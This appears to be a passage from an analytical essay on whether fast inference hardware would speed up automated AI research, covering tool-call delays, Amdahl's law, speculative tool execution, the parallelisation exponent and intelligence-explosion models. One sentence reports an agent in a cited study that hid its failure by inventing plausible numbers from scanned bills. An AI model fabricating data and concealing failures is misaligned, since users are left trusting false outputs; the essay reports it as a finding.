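| Yuan and colleagues | Five agent benchmarks | 2–29% | 2.9–11 | 3.4–50 |
| *OSWorld-Human* | Operating a computer | 4–24% | 3.4–9.2 | 4.2–25 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the speed of the models. When a model generates tokens more slowly, tools take up a smaller share of the total time. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each stream ran at only about 30 tokens per second. Tools took up to 17.6% of the time on that benchmark. If the model had generated 84 tokens per second, like Claude Sonnet 5 in Wiedmann and colleagues' study, the same tools would have taken about 37%.

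Requests also vary widely around the average. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of all tool time. The median request had 28.8 seconds of model time and 0.3 seconds of tool time. Faster tokens would therefore speed up a typical request a great deal but barely affect the few long requests that take up most of the total time.

This may explain why Cerebras' results look so much better. Writing a legal brief or answering an exam question rarely involves a command that runs for several minutes, but research engineering often does, even excluding training runs. In *AgentCgroup*, software tests took up 73% of one agent's command-running time and 45% of another's. The developers studied by Zhu and colleagues were building and evaluating computer systems, so their sessions are probably a better guide to an automated AI researcher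 than GDPval is.

### Waiting for the first token

Faster decoding shortens only part of the model's time, because that time also includes the wait for the first token. Zhu and colleagues estimate this wait at 3.1 seconds per step for Codex, which then wrote about 61 tokens per second. An average Codex step produced 415 tokens, which took about 6.8 seconds, so the wait made up nearly a third of the model's time.

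Making only the writing 14 times as fast would shorten such a step from 9.9 seconds to 3.6, a 2.8-fold speedup. If Claude Code has a similar wait, faster tokens would leave about 72% of its time unaffected, rather than 59%, and the agent would finish only 1.4 times as fast.

Reading the prompt probably accounts for little of this wait. Yuan and colleagues found that prefill took 1.4 to 9.0% of the model's time, because the server kept the KV cache from earlier steps and processed only the new text. The rest of the 3.1 seconds is more likely queueing and network delays, which a provider can reduce by running its servers less full.

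But keeping the caches requires memory. When Yuan and colleagues raised the maximum number of agents on their server from 15 to 20, the caches no longer fit. The share of the prompt that the server could reuse fell from 99% to 17%, and each stream slowed from 30 tokens per second to 17. SRAM machines have even less room for caches.

### Faster tools

Once the tokens are fast, speeding up the tools becomes very valuable. If the tools run k times as fast, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (f/k + (1 − f)/m). With f at 59% and tokens 14 times as fast, the results are:

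| Speed of tools | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6 |
| 2 times as fast | 3.1 |
| 5 times as fast | 6.8 |

Doubling the speed of the tools nearly doubles the speed of the whole agent. A company could do this by giving each agent a computer with more processor cores, starting test environments in advance, or running only the tests that a change could affect. Some commands, such as a download from a slow website, can't easily run faster.

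Some of the delay comes from outside the tools. Zhu and colleagues found that about 253,000 Codex tool calls took 418 hours in total, of which about 78 fell outside the time the tools reported running. Those 78 hours could include asking for permission, starting a command line and passing on the results. An agent that runs without a person approving its commands would avoid part of this delay.

Better judgement would also help. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, the language model could answer multiple-choice astronomy questions with 97% accuracy by itself. Nearly every agent still spent time running a weaker specialist model, and the average accuracy was 69%.

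### Starting tools before the model asks

Software can also start a tool early. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a method that resembles speculative decoding:

1. A small, fast model reads the same prompt as the main model and guesses which tool it will call.
2. The software starts that tool while the main model is still writing.
3. If the main model asks for the same call, the software uses the result it already has or waits for the tool to finish.
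4. If the guess was wrong, the software runs the correct call as usual.

*Executing as You Generate* (2026) describes a simpler version for code, in which each piece of a program runs while the model writes the next.

Both methods run the tool while the model is still writing, so they save less time as the model gets faster. If the tool runs for 10 seconds, starting it when the model starts writing saves 4 seconds when the model writes for 4 seconds, but only 0.3 seconds when it writes for 0.3.

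*AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used recorded Terminal-Bench runs to measure how much time an agent could save by guessing its calls in advance. Perfect guesses one step ahead would save at most 43.3% of total time at 50 tokens per second and 25.7% at 1,000. Perfect guesses five steps ahead would raise the limit at 1,000 tokens per second to 65.2%. But the chance of guessing every call correctly fell from 20.9% for one step to 1.2% for five.

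AOSpec predicts only the slow call that matters, rather than the whole chain, and runs it in an isolated copy of the agent's files. It uses the result if the agent later makes exactly that call and the agent's files are in the same state as when the copy was made. AOSpec also guesses what a running tool will return so that the model can start its next step early, and discards that step if the guess is wrong.

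This reduced the total time by 11.8% at 50 tokens per second and 32.5% at 1,000. The 32.5% reduction is equivalent to a 1.5x speedup, on top of the gain from faster tokens. Chen and colleagues got these results by replaying recorded runs and calculating how long the model would have taken to write, so a live system may perform differently. The method also needs extra computers for the copies, and it doesn't work for actions the software can't isolate, such as sending an email.

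*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a less strict method, in which the software can accept several steps in a row from a small model without having the large model choose them again. On a set of customer-service tasks for a telecom company, this cut the total time by 18.6% with no loss in score.

Running tools early saves much less time when agents reason at length. *ETA* (2026) reports that its agents often kept reasoning after an early tool call had returned its result. This extra reasoning took up 38.9% of the total time, nine times as much as running tools early could save. *ETA* stops the reasoning once the model's choice of tool call is stable and the result is ready. Faster tokens would also cut the time spent on that reasoning, so these agents stand to gain the most from SRAM chips.

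### Handing work to subagents

The measured shares of tool time include some work that faster tokens would speed up. An agent can give part of its job to another agent, called a subagent, and researchers usually count the subagent's whole run as one tool call. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, such a call took about a minute on average for some coding tasks and up to 15 minutes for web research. Much of that time was probably spent generating tokens. Subagents accounted for 17% of tool time for one agent in *AgentCgroup*, so the effect on f can be significant.

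Running several subagents at once can raise f if they have to share a computer. Suppose a job would take one agent 30 minutes of writing and 30 minutes of tests, and the agent splits it evenly among four subagents. If each subagent has its own computer for the tests, both parts shrink to 7.5 minutes and f stays at 50%. If they share one computer that runs one test at a time, the writing shrinks to 7.5 minutes but the tests still take 30, so f rises to 80%. Tokens that come 14 times as fast would then make the job only 1.2 times as fast.

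In practice, agents still do most things one after another. Zhu and colleagues found an average of only 1.2 tool calls per step.

### How fast is an agent compared with a person?

People speak at about 150 words per minute, or roughly 3 tokens per second. An agent writing 750 tokens per second is about 250 times as fast as a person by that measure, but 56 times as fast on the scale that Dean used for *AI 2027*. Neither number measures how long the agent would take to do a person's job.

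A model that writes tokens faster may not finish a task sooner, because models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. In Wiedmann and colleagues' RNA task, the smallest model wrote 127 tokens per second and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 84, so the smallest model was 1.5 times as fast. But over 720 runs it used 3.3 times as many tokens, 15.3 million compared with Sonnet 5's 4.6 million.

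Writing less isn't always faster either. Yuan and colleagues tested Google's Gemma model on data analysis tasks with and without reasoning. It averaged 18 turns per task with reasoning and 109 without, mostly because without reasoning it kept repeating edits that didn't work. 95% of the 2,757 edits it attempted without reasoning failed.

Agents can also spend a long time producing poor results. *BIABench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol agents on analyzing biological images. Runs with very poor results took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for fairly good ones. Within the same task, slower runs scored about as well as faster ones, so the poor runs may have taken longer only because their tasks were harder. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems and found that longer runs didn't lead to better submissions.

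It is therefore better to compare how long people and agents take to finish the same tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) did this for several types of office and computer work. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast as people. But their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower. Some agents hid their failures. One couldn't read the numbers on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet.

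The original *GDPval* study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much time such errors can add. Experienced professionals estimated how long each task would take them, and the average was 404 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, taking about 4.5 minutes. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review the result and preferred it to a human's work only 39% of the time. If the expert redid the task in the other 61% of cases, the average time would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

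The table shows these results and an estimate of what would happen if GPT-5 finished its part 5.6 times as fast, the speedup Sol had in Cerebras' test.

| Model | Speed of the model alone, relative to an expert | One attempt, then the expert redoes failures | Repeated attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5, 5.6 times as fast | about 500 | 1.13 | 1.44 |

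GPT-4o was the fastest model in the study, but using it would have slowed the experts down because so much of its work needed redoing. Making GPT-5 faster would hardly change the overall result. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their method is somewhat unfair to the models, since it ignores the time people spend checking human work. The experts also reported their own times, though other professionals checked those times. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a model with a higher success rate would save much more time.

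For an automated researcher that works without an expert checking every task, the office study's estimate of 8.5 times human speed is a more useful starting point. If tokens 14 times as fast made that agent 1.6 times as fast overall, in line with Zhu and colleagues' data, it would work about 14 times as fast as a person. With the 5.6-fold speedup that Cerebras measured, it would work about 48 times as fast as a person. Both figures are rough, because the agents in the office study used older models at unknown token speeds. Both figures also count only successful attempts. If half of the attempts failed and the agent could tell which ones, it would need an average of two tries per success, and the range would fall to about 7 to 24 times human speed.

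## Are a few fast researchers worth more than many slow ones?

For the price of one stream at 750 tokens per second on a full cluster of 40 wafers, an AI company could run about 9 to 18 streams at 100 tokens per second on GPUs. The fast stream produces 7.5 times as many tokens as each slow one, so the slow streams produce more in total. If 18 researchers got through 18 times as much research as one, the slow streams would be the better purchase. Research can rarely be divided that well, so the choice depends on how much output is lost by splitting the work.

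### Why more researchers don't bring proportionally more progress

Doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of useful discoveries, whereas a company that builds a second identical factory makes twice as many goods. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that two teams can make the same discovery, and the second discovery is nearly worthless because everyone could already use the first (Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

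Duplicated work reduces the benefit of adding researchers. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they test about 63 different ideas between them, while 200 researchers test about 87. Doubling the number of researchers adds only 37% to the number of ideas tested. A manager who assigns the ideas can prevent this duplication, but only as long as there are at least as many good ideas as researchers.

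Some steps also have to wait for earlier results. In Trammell's example, engineers want to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds, and no number of engineers could finish that in ten minutes. Or suppose a project has 20 experiments, each based on the result of the last, and a researcher needs a day to plan and interpret each one. Leaving aside the time the experiments take to run, the project takes 20 days however many people join it. A researcher who worked 14 times as fast would need about a day and a half.

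Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to skip the waiting by running every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Just storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Researchers also have to keep up with each other's work, which for AI agents takes tokens and memory. If 1,000 copies each wrote a 500-token summary of their results, a copy that read all the summaries would need 500,000 tokens of context, about five times the median that Xie and colleagues found for coding agents. On a wafer, the memory used for that context could otherwise hold the caches of several more copies.

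### The parallelisation exponent

Growth economists combine these losses into a single number, λ (lambda). A common form of their equation is

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate or obstruct each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

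Working faster avoids this drawback. If every researcher did everything twice as fast, the field would reach each result in half the time, so the rate of progress would double whatever λ is. The table compares the two.

| λ | Progress with twice the researchers | Progress with 18 times the researchers | Increase in researchers worth as much as doubling everyone's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 5.7 times |
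| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 5.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 8.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 18 times | 2 times |

At λ = 0.6, 18 slow researchers achieve less than one who works 7.5 times as fast. At 0.75 they achieve slightly more.

The value of 0.6 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought that models what happens after AI takes over AI research. It considers replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It also assumes that researchers' work accounts for half of software progress and computing power for experiments the other half, which weakens the effect of both changes. In this model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making each of them 30 times as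 fast speeds it up by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they give a factor of 15.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for technology in general. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) requires only that λ be at most 1. It calculates the number of AI researchers by dividing a company's effective computing power by the amount each copy needs, so it doesn't consider whether the company would do better with fewer, faster copies.

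### Why the value of λ is so uncertain

Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence about λ. In its simulations, it varies the product of λ and researchers' share of progress from 0.15 to 0.6. If that share were fixed at a half, λ would range from 0.3 to 1.2.

Economists have plenty of data on how many researchers a field employed and how fast it advanced, but these data mostly reveal the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and productivity in the whole economy by 1.25%. In steady growth, the growth rate of productivity equals the growth rate of researchers times λ/β. A λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4 fits these numbers exactly, but so do a λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6. Productivity could therefore be growing more slowly than the number of researchers because researchers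 get in each other's way (a lower λ) or because ideas are getting harder to find (a higher β).

The ratio is enough to judge whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI does the research, which is the main question in these reports. An earlier report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research. In Forethought's model, any value above 1 implies acceleration. But choosing between faster AI researchers and more copies of them requires knowing λ itself.

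Forethought also cites a survey of five AI researchers on how much its 30-by-30 workforce would speed up progress. Their direct answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, but when they estimated each source of the speedup separately, the total came to 28 times. If researchers' work accounts for half of progress, the first figure implies a λ of 0.35 and the second 0.96, which support nearly opposite conclusions about fast chips.

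λ probably also changes with the size of the workforce. At λ = 0.4, 1,000 researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast. It is hard to believe that one ordinary engineer could match a large AI company that way. It is much easier to believe that a company of 1,000 would gain only 32% by hiring another 1,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a reason, which it credits to Trammell: a growing workforce divides up the easiest tasks to divide first, so each further researcher adds less. If so, estimates from human research teams are probably too high for a workforce of hundreds of thousands of AI copies.

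### Epoch AI's limit on parallel research

Trammell thinks the standard equation goes wrong at such numbers. It implies that even with a low λ, adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit. At λ = 0.6, for example, each 46-fold increase in researchers makes progress about ten times as fast. The robot factory shows why this can't be right.

His alternative adds a second input he calls "parallelization technology", which means the tools and methods for dividing up research, running the parts at the same time and combining the results. One example is the software for "agent teams" that Anthropic developed to coordinate many AI agents. A good simulator of the factory would be another, because engineers could test many changes at once. In his model, useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. Once the technology is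 the limit, more researchers add nothing until it improves.

What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly the limit rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The standard models' results hold |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Progress still accelerates explosively, but later |
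| Only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating |

These results assume that AI software has so far improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If it hasn't, Trammell's model gives no explosion on fixed hardware in any of the three cases.

A toy model in Forethought's earlier report shows how much parallel work matters. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and progress in the model becomes infinite after 8 months.

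In Forethought's toy model, two researchers always write twice as many papers as one, which means λ is 1. With a λ of 0.6 and everything else the same, the doublings would take 2 months, then 1.98, then 1.96, and the explosion would take about 16 years. But if each gain in efficiency made the one researcher twice as fast, instead of adding a second, the explosion would still take 8 months with a λ of 0.6. Forethought uses the toy model only to explain the feedback loop, and its estimates from real data include some of the losses from working in parallel.

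Other recent work is more optimistic about large numbers of AI researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances quickly enough. But two months later, Trammell wrote that no model of technological development used by economists or AI forecasters had yet included parallelization technology.

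*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI research will likely get harder, but that this may be only "a minor friction". It cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the pace of chip improvement came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It argues that an AI company could probably run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work on its chips.

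This comparison leaves out the time the chip industry had to adapt. The industry added researchers over decades, while also developing design software, standard interfaces and specialised suppliers that let them work separately. An AI company that added 20 times as many copies within hours would have to coordinate them with its existing tools.

Trammell doesn't estimate where the limit lies or how fast it would rise, and he says hardly anyone has studied the question. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. That would distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

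If the limit does bind, it strengthens the case for fast chips. Trammell names faster-running chips as one of the few things that could shorten a sequence of dependent computations. More chips of the same speed would only let more sequences run at once.

### When more speed is worth the cost

λ makes it possible to calculate how much a company should pay for speed. Let progress be

P = s × N^λ

where N is the number of copies and s is the speed of each. The hardware for one copy costs k(s), which rises with speed. A fixed budget B therefore buys N = B ÷ k(s) copies, and progress becomes

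P = s × (B ÷ k(s))^λ

Raising s by 1% raises the first factor by 1%. If it also raises the cost per copy by e percent, the company can afford about e percent fewer copies, which lowers the second factor by about λ × e percent. More speed therefore pays as long as

e < 1 ÷ λ

At λ = 0.6, a company should keep buying speed until a further 1% increase adds about 1.7% to the cost of each copy. That threshold is 1.3% at λ = 0.75 and 2.5% at λ = 0.4.

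If tokens cost the same at every speed, a copy that runs twice as fast costs twice as much per hour, and e is 1. The company should then choose fewer, faster copies for any λ below 1, so slow copies make sense only because fast tokens cost more.

On GPUs, e rises with speed. SemiAnalysis' costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB200 rack imply an e of about 1.4 between 46 and 104 tokens per second. For DeepSeek R1 on B200s without multi-token prediction, e is about 3.1 between 50 and 125 tokens per second. At λ = 0.6, the first increase in speed is worth its cost, but the second isn't. So a company that runs all its researchers at the cheapest speed is probably wasting some of its chips, even if it never buys an SRAM machine.

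The formula assumes that the model's writing, its tools, its experiments and the exchange of results between copies all speed up together. If only the writing speeds up, s has to be the speed at which a copy finishes its work, which may be much lower than its writing speed. The formula also assumes that the fast and slow copies are equally capable. Forethought's assumption that researchers' work accounts for half of progress makes the difference between the two options smaller, but it doesn't change which is better because it affects speed and numbers equally.

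The formula also compares the pace of progress at only one moment, and a faster chip raises that pace only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in growth models of this kind, a fixed population of researchers can't sustain exponential growth as ideas get harder to find. To sustain it, gains in software efficiency have to keep enlarging the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges a human one.

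### Applying the formula to market prices

AI companies don't publish what fast streams cost them, but their prices can serve as a rough substitute. If a fast tier runs m times as fast and charges p times as much per token, a copy costs p × m times as much per hour. For the same money, a customer gets 1/(p × m) as many copies. The fast tier is the better choice if m is greater than (p × m)^λ, or

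λ < ln m ÷ ln(p × m)

The table shows this threshold for several fast tiers. Speed pays if the true λ is below the number in the last column.

| Service | How much faster work gets done | Price per token | Cost per copy | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | 5 times | 0.57 |
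| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 8 times | 6 times | 48 times | 0.54 |
| Ultrafast at GPT-5.6 Sol's speed | 14 times | 6 times | 84 times | 0.60 |
| The same, if tasks finish 5.6 times sooner | 5.6 times | 6 times | 34 times | 0.49 |
| The same, if tasks finish 1.6 times sooner | 1.6 times | 6 times | 10 times | 0.21 |

The last three rows are illustrations that combine the advertised speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras with the price ratio of later OpenAI models. The 5.6x speedup comes from Cerebras' own test on office tasks, and the 1.6x speedup comes from applying Amdahl's law to the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. The cost per copy is lower in those two rows because customers pay nothing while an agent waits for a tool.

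For the 14-fold speedup, suppose a budget pays for either 8,400 standard copies or 100 fast ones:

- At λ = 0.4, the fast team makes 2.4 times as much progress.
- At λ = 0.6, the two teams are almost equal.
- At λ = 0.75, the slow team makes twice as much progress.

A limit like Trammell's would favour the fast team. If the company could usefully coordinate only 5,000 copies, the fast team would be about a third ahead at λ = 0.6.

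A company that owns its chips should compare hardware costs instead, which are more favorable to fast streams. A stream on a full 40-wafer cluster runs 7.5 times as fast as a GPU stream at 100 tokens per second and costs 9 to 18 times as much. The threshold is then 0.70 to 0.92. That whole range is above Forethought's λ of 0.6, and its upper end is also above the λ used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. On a minimal cluster of 24 wafers, where each stream costs 20 to 40 times as much as a GPU stream, the threshold falls to 0.55 to 0.67.

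Waiting for tools can reverse this result. If an agent running at 100 tokens per second spends half its time waiting for tools, raising its speed to 750 would make it finish only 1.8 times as fast. If its cache stayed on the wafers during every tool call, the threshold would fall to between 0.20 and 0.26, and slow copies would almost certainly be better. If other agents could use that space while it waited, the threshold would be 0.39 to 0.76. So software that moves caches on and off the wafers quickly may matter as much as wafer speed to the value of a fast researcher.

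### Could AI copies work together better than people?

Estimates of λ are based on human researchers, who need years of training and can't directly share what they know. Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate. New copies can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, and they can share code and experiment logs without meetings or onboarding. He expects this to bring a large but limited one-time improvement.

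A higher λ would weaken the case for speed considerably. At λ = 0.8, the 8,400 standard copies would make 2.5 times as much progress as the 100 fast ones. On a full wafer cluster, speed would still be worthwhile at the lower estimate of hardware costs but not at the higher one.

But identical copies may also duplicate more work than people do. If 100 copies of a model rank 100 ideas in the same order and each tries its favourite, they will all test the same idea. They can avoid this by sharing a list and each taking a different idea. Trammell notes that current copies have strongly correlated biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. He thinks developers could eventually use fine-tuning and continual learning to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

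λ could therefore turn out higher or lower for AI copies than for people, depending on the software that coordinates them. An AI company could measure this for its own agents far more easily than economists can for human scientists, because it can run the same project repeatedly with teams of different sizes.

### Mixed teams of fast and slow copies

A company can run some of its AI copies faster than others. Most projects have a critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. Speeding up that chain shortens the project, while speeding up other work often just gets it done before it's needed.

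Suppose a project has 100 hours of work that one copy has to do in sequence, followed by 10,000 hours of work that divides perfectly among copies. The budget pays for 200 slow copies, and one copy that runs 14 times as fast costs as much as 84 slow ones.

| Team | Sequential work | Divisible work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 slow copies | 100 hours | 50 hours | 150 hours |
| 2 fast copies | 7 hours | 357 hours | 364 hours |
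| 1 fast copy and 116 slow ones | 7 hours | 86 hours | 93 hours |

The mixed team finishes first by a wide margin, and the team of only fast copies is the slowest of the three. A customer who pays by the token does even better, because the fast copy costs nothing once its part is done. The customer could keep all 200 slow copies for the divisible work and finish in 57 hours, for about 5% more than the slow copies alone would cost.

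In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force run competing projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development, especially when it wanted a large technical advance. If the researchers are AIs, this suggests using many slow copies to explore different approaches, then giving the most promising one to fast copies. But a fast copy can learn from each attempt before starting the next, whereas copies that try 84 approaches at once can't learn from one another until they finish.

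The hard part is knowing in advance which work is on the critical path. Managers can often plan the critical path of an engineering project, but in research an unexpected result can turn a side experiment into the step that the rest of the project depends on. The company would then have to move a running agent and its context from a slow machine to a fast one.

A wafer cluster is economical only when it is nearly full, so a company would also need hundreds of simultaneous critical paths to justify the cluster. A large laboratory with many projects might have that many. A smaller laboratory could speed up a single agent on GPUs instead.

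### When the faster model is less capable

So far, we have assumed that the fast and slow copies run the same model. In practice, a company often gets speed by using a smaller model, as OpenAI did with Codex-Spark. This is especially tempting on SRAM machines, which have little memory.

Lower quality reduces the value of speed. If a model writes 14 times as fast but each token contributes half as much to the research, the model is effectively only 7 times as fast. At 84 times the cost per copy, this lowers the threshold for λ from 0.60 to 0.44. The loss could also be larger than the average drop in quality, because if the smaller model can't solve a step on the critical path, its speed on the other steps doesn't help.

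Future improvements in software could be divided between running more copies, making them faster and making them more capable. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective computing power might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. At λ = 0.6, the extra copies would be worth a factor of 63 and the extra speed a factor of 4. Forethought suggests that each copy would then be about three times as far above a top human expert as that expert is above a median one. Trammell also lists better research judgement as a separate way for AI to speed up research, one that doesn't depend on how well copies work in parallel.

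## Do experiments and human review hold a fast researcher back?

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, usually by training a model with a change and comparing it with one trained without it. The length of a training run depends on how fast its own chips do the arithmetic, so the run takes the same time whether the agent that designed it writes 50 or 750 tokens per second.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) describes a hypothetical future training run that takes 15,000 H100-hours and produces a model about as good as GPT-4. On 100 H100s, this run would take 150 hours. If an agent needs another 40 hours to write the code and analyse the results, the whole cycle takes 190 hours. An agent 14 times as fast would finish its part in about 3 hours, but the cycle would still take 153 hours, a speedup of only 1.2, as Amdahl's law predicts.

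The company could give the run 1,000 H100s instead. If the work divided perfectly, the run would take 15 hours, and the faster agent would shorten the cycle from 55 hours to 18. In practice, training doesn't divide perfectly, because the chips have to exchange results. Nine other experiments would also have to wait for those chips. Fast researchers therefore gain most when a company runs its experiments one after another on many chips, rather than side by side on fewer chips each.

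Fast inference also competes with experiments for money. At 16 GPUs per million dollars, the $80,000 to $160,000 of hardware behind one fast stream would buy 1.3 to 2.6 GPUs. Giving those up matters little to a laboratory that has hundreds of GPUs for each researcher's experiments, but a lot to one that has only a few. A full cluster of 256 streams costs as much as 320 to 640 GPUs.

Companies already spend a growing share of their chips on agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July post in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median user of agents in its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August,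 at the prices customers pay. At the $1.86 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis assumes, $600 would rent about 13 GPUs for a day. At Ultrafast's price, which is six times higher, the same tokens would cost as much as renting 80 GPUs. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, so these figures overstate what it gives up.

### Three imaginary companies

No one has yet seen a company whose AI agents do all its research. The essay therefore imagines one, and compares it with two companies that have human staff:

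| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All equal to the median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |
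| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp represents a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after 200,000 AI copies take over its research, each working 50 times as fast as a human. In one calendar year, each copy does 50 years of work. The company still has 10 million H100s during that year, which provide as much computing as 200,000 H100s would over 50 years.

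The argument has three steps:

1. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and no exceptional researchers. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves.
2. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp again multiplies the time by 50. It also multiplies the staff by 50, instead of 5, and improves their quality.
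3. Unless today's ratio of labour to computing power happens to be special, the second change should help at least as much as the first. AutomatedCorp should therefore make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and the essay's best guess is 20 times.

But by the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect automation to help very little.

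The staff numbers allow for some of the losses from working in parallel. With a λ of 0.7 for the first change, 5 times the staff is worth a factor of about 3, as is 50 times the staff with a λ of 0.3 for the second.

The 50-fold speed includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock and some credit for better coordination. By the lower estimate, a fast agent with ordinary tools finishes tasks 14 times as fast as a person, which becomes 42 times with the same factor of 3. The essay also assumes that each copy needs about 10 H100s, so the workforce uses a fifth of the company's chips.

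### Objections and replies

Several commenters doubted that we can learn much about AutomatedCorp from SlowCorp. One pointed out that today's research methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. A researcher who suddenly received 625,000 H100s would struggle to use them, and an ordinary large training run wouldn't finish within SlowCorp's week. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions would have developed more parallel training methods and automated more of its testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but no one can say by how much.

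The essay also addresses a related objection, that companies may have chosen a balance of staff and chips from which losing labour hurts more than gaining it helps. Its example is a farm that would produce far less wheat if it lost 99% of its water but would gain little from 100 times as much. The essay replies that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and that both labour and chips remained useful throughout. But, as the commenter noted, that growth took years, so researchers had time to adapt.

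Another commenter argued that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and that the number they can run hasn't grown, because the models grew along with the computing power. The author replied that this would be true only if small experiments taught very little about large models, which seemed implausible. A company could also aim for a smaller final model. By giving up a factor of about 1,000 in training compute, or roughly four years of algorithmic progress, it could run many experiments near that model's size. The commenter agreed that this might work, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2.

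Another objection, especially relevant to fast inference chips, is that AutomatedCorp appears to have 50 years to run experiments, but its GPUs run for only one. For a researcher working 50 times as fast as a person, a 12-hour run feels like 25 days. The author asks readers to ignore this, for example by imagining that SlowCorp's GPUs are 50 times as fast as ordinary ones and AutomatedCorp's are 50 times as slow. That makes the comparison consistent, but a real company that speeds up only its agents can't ignore the delay.

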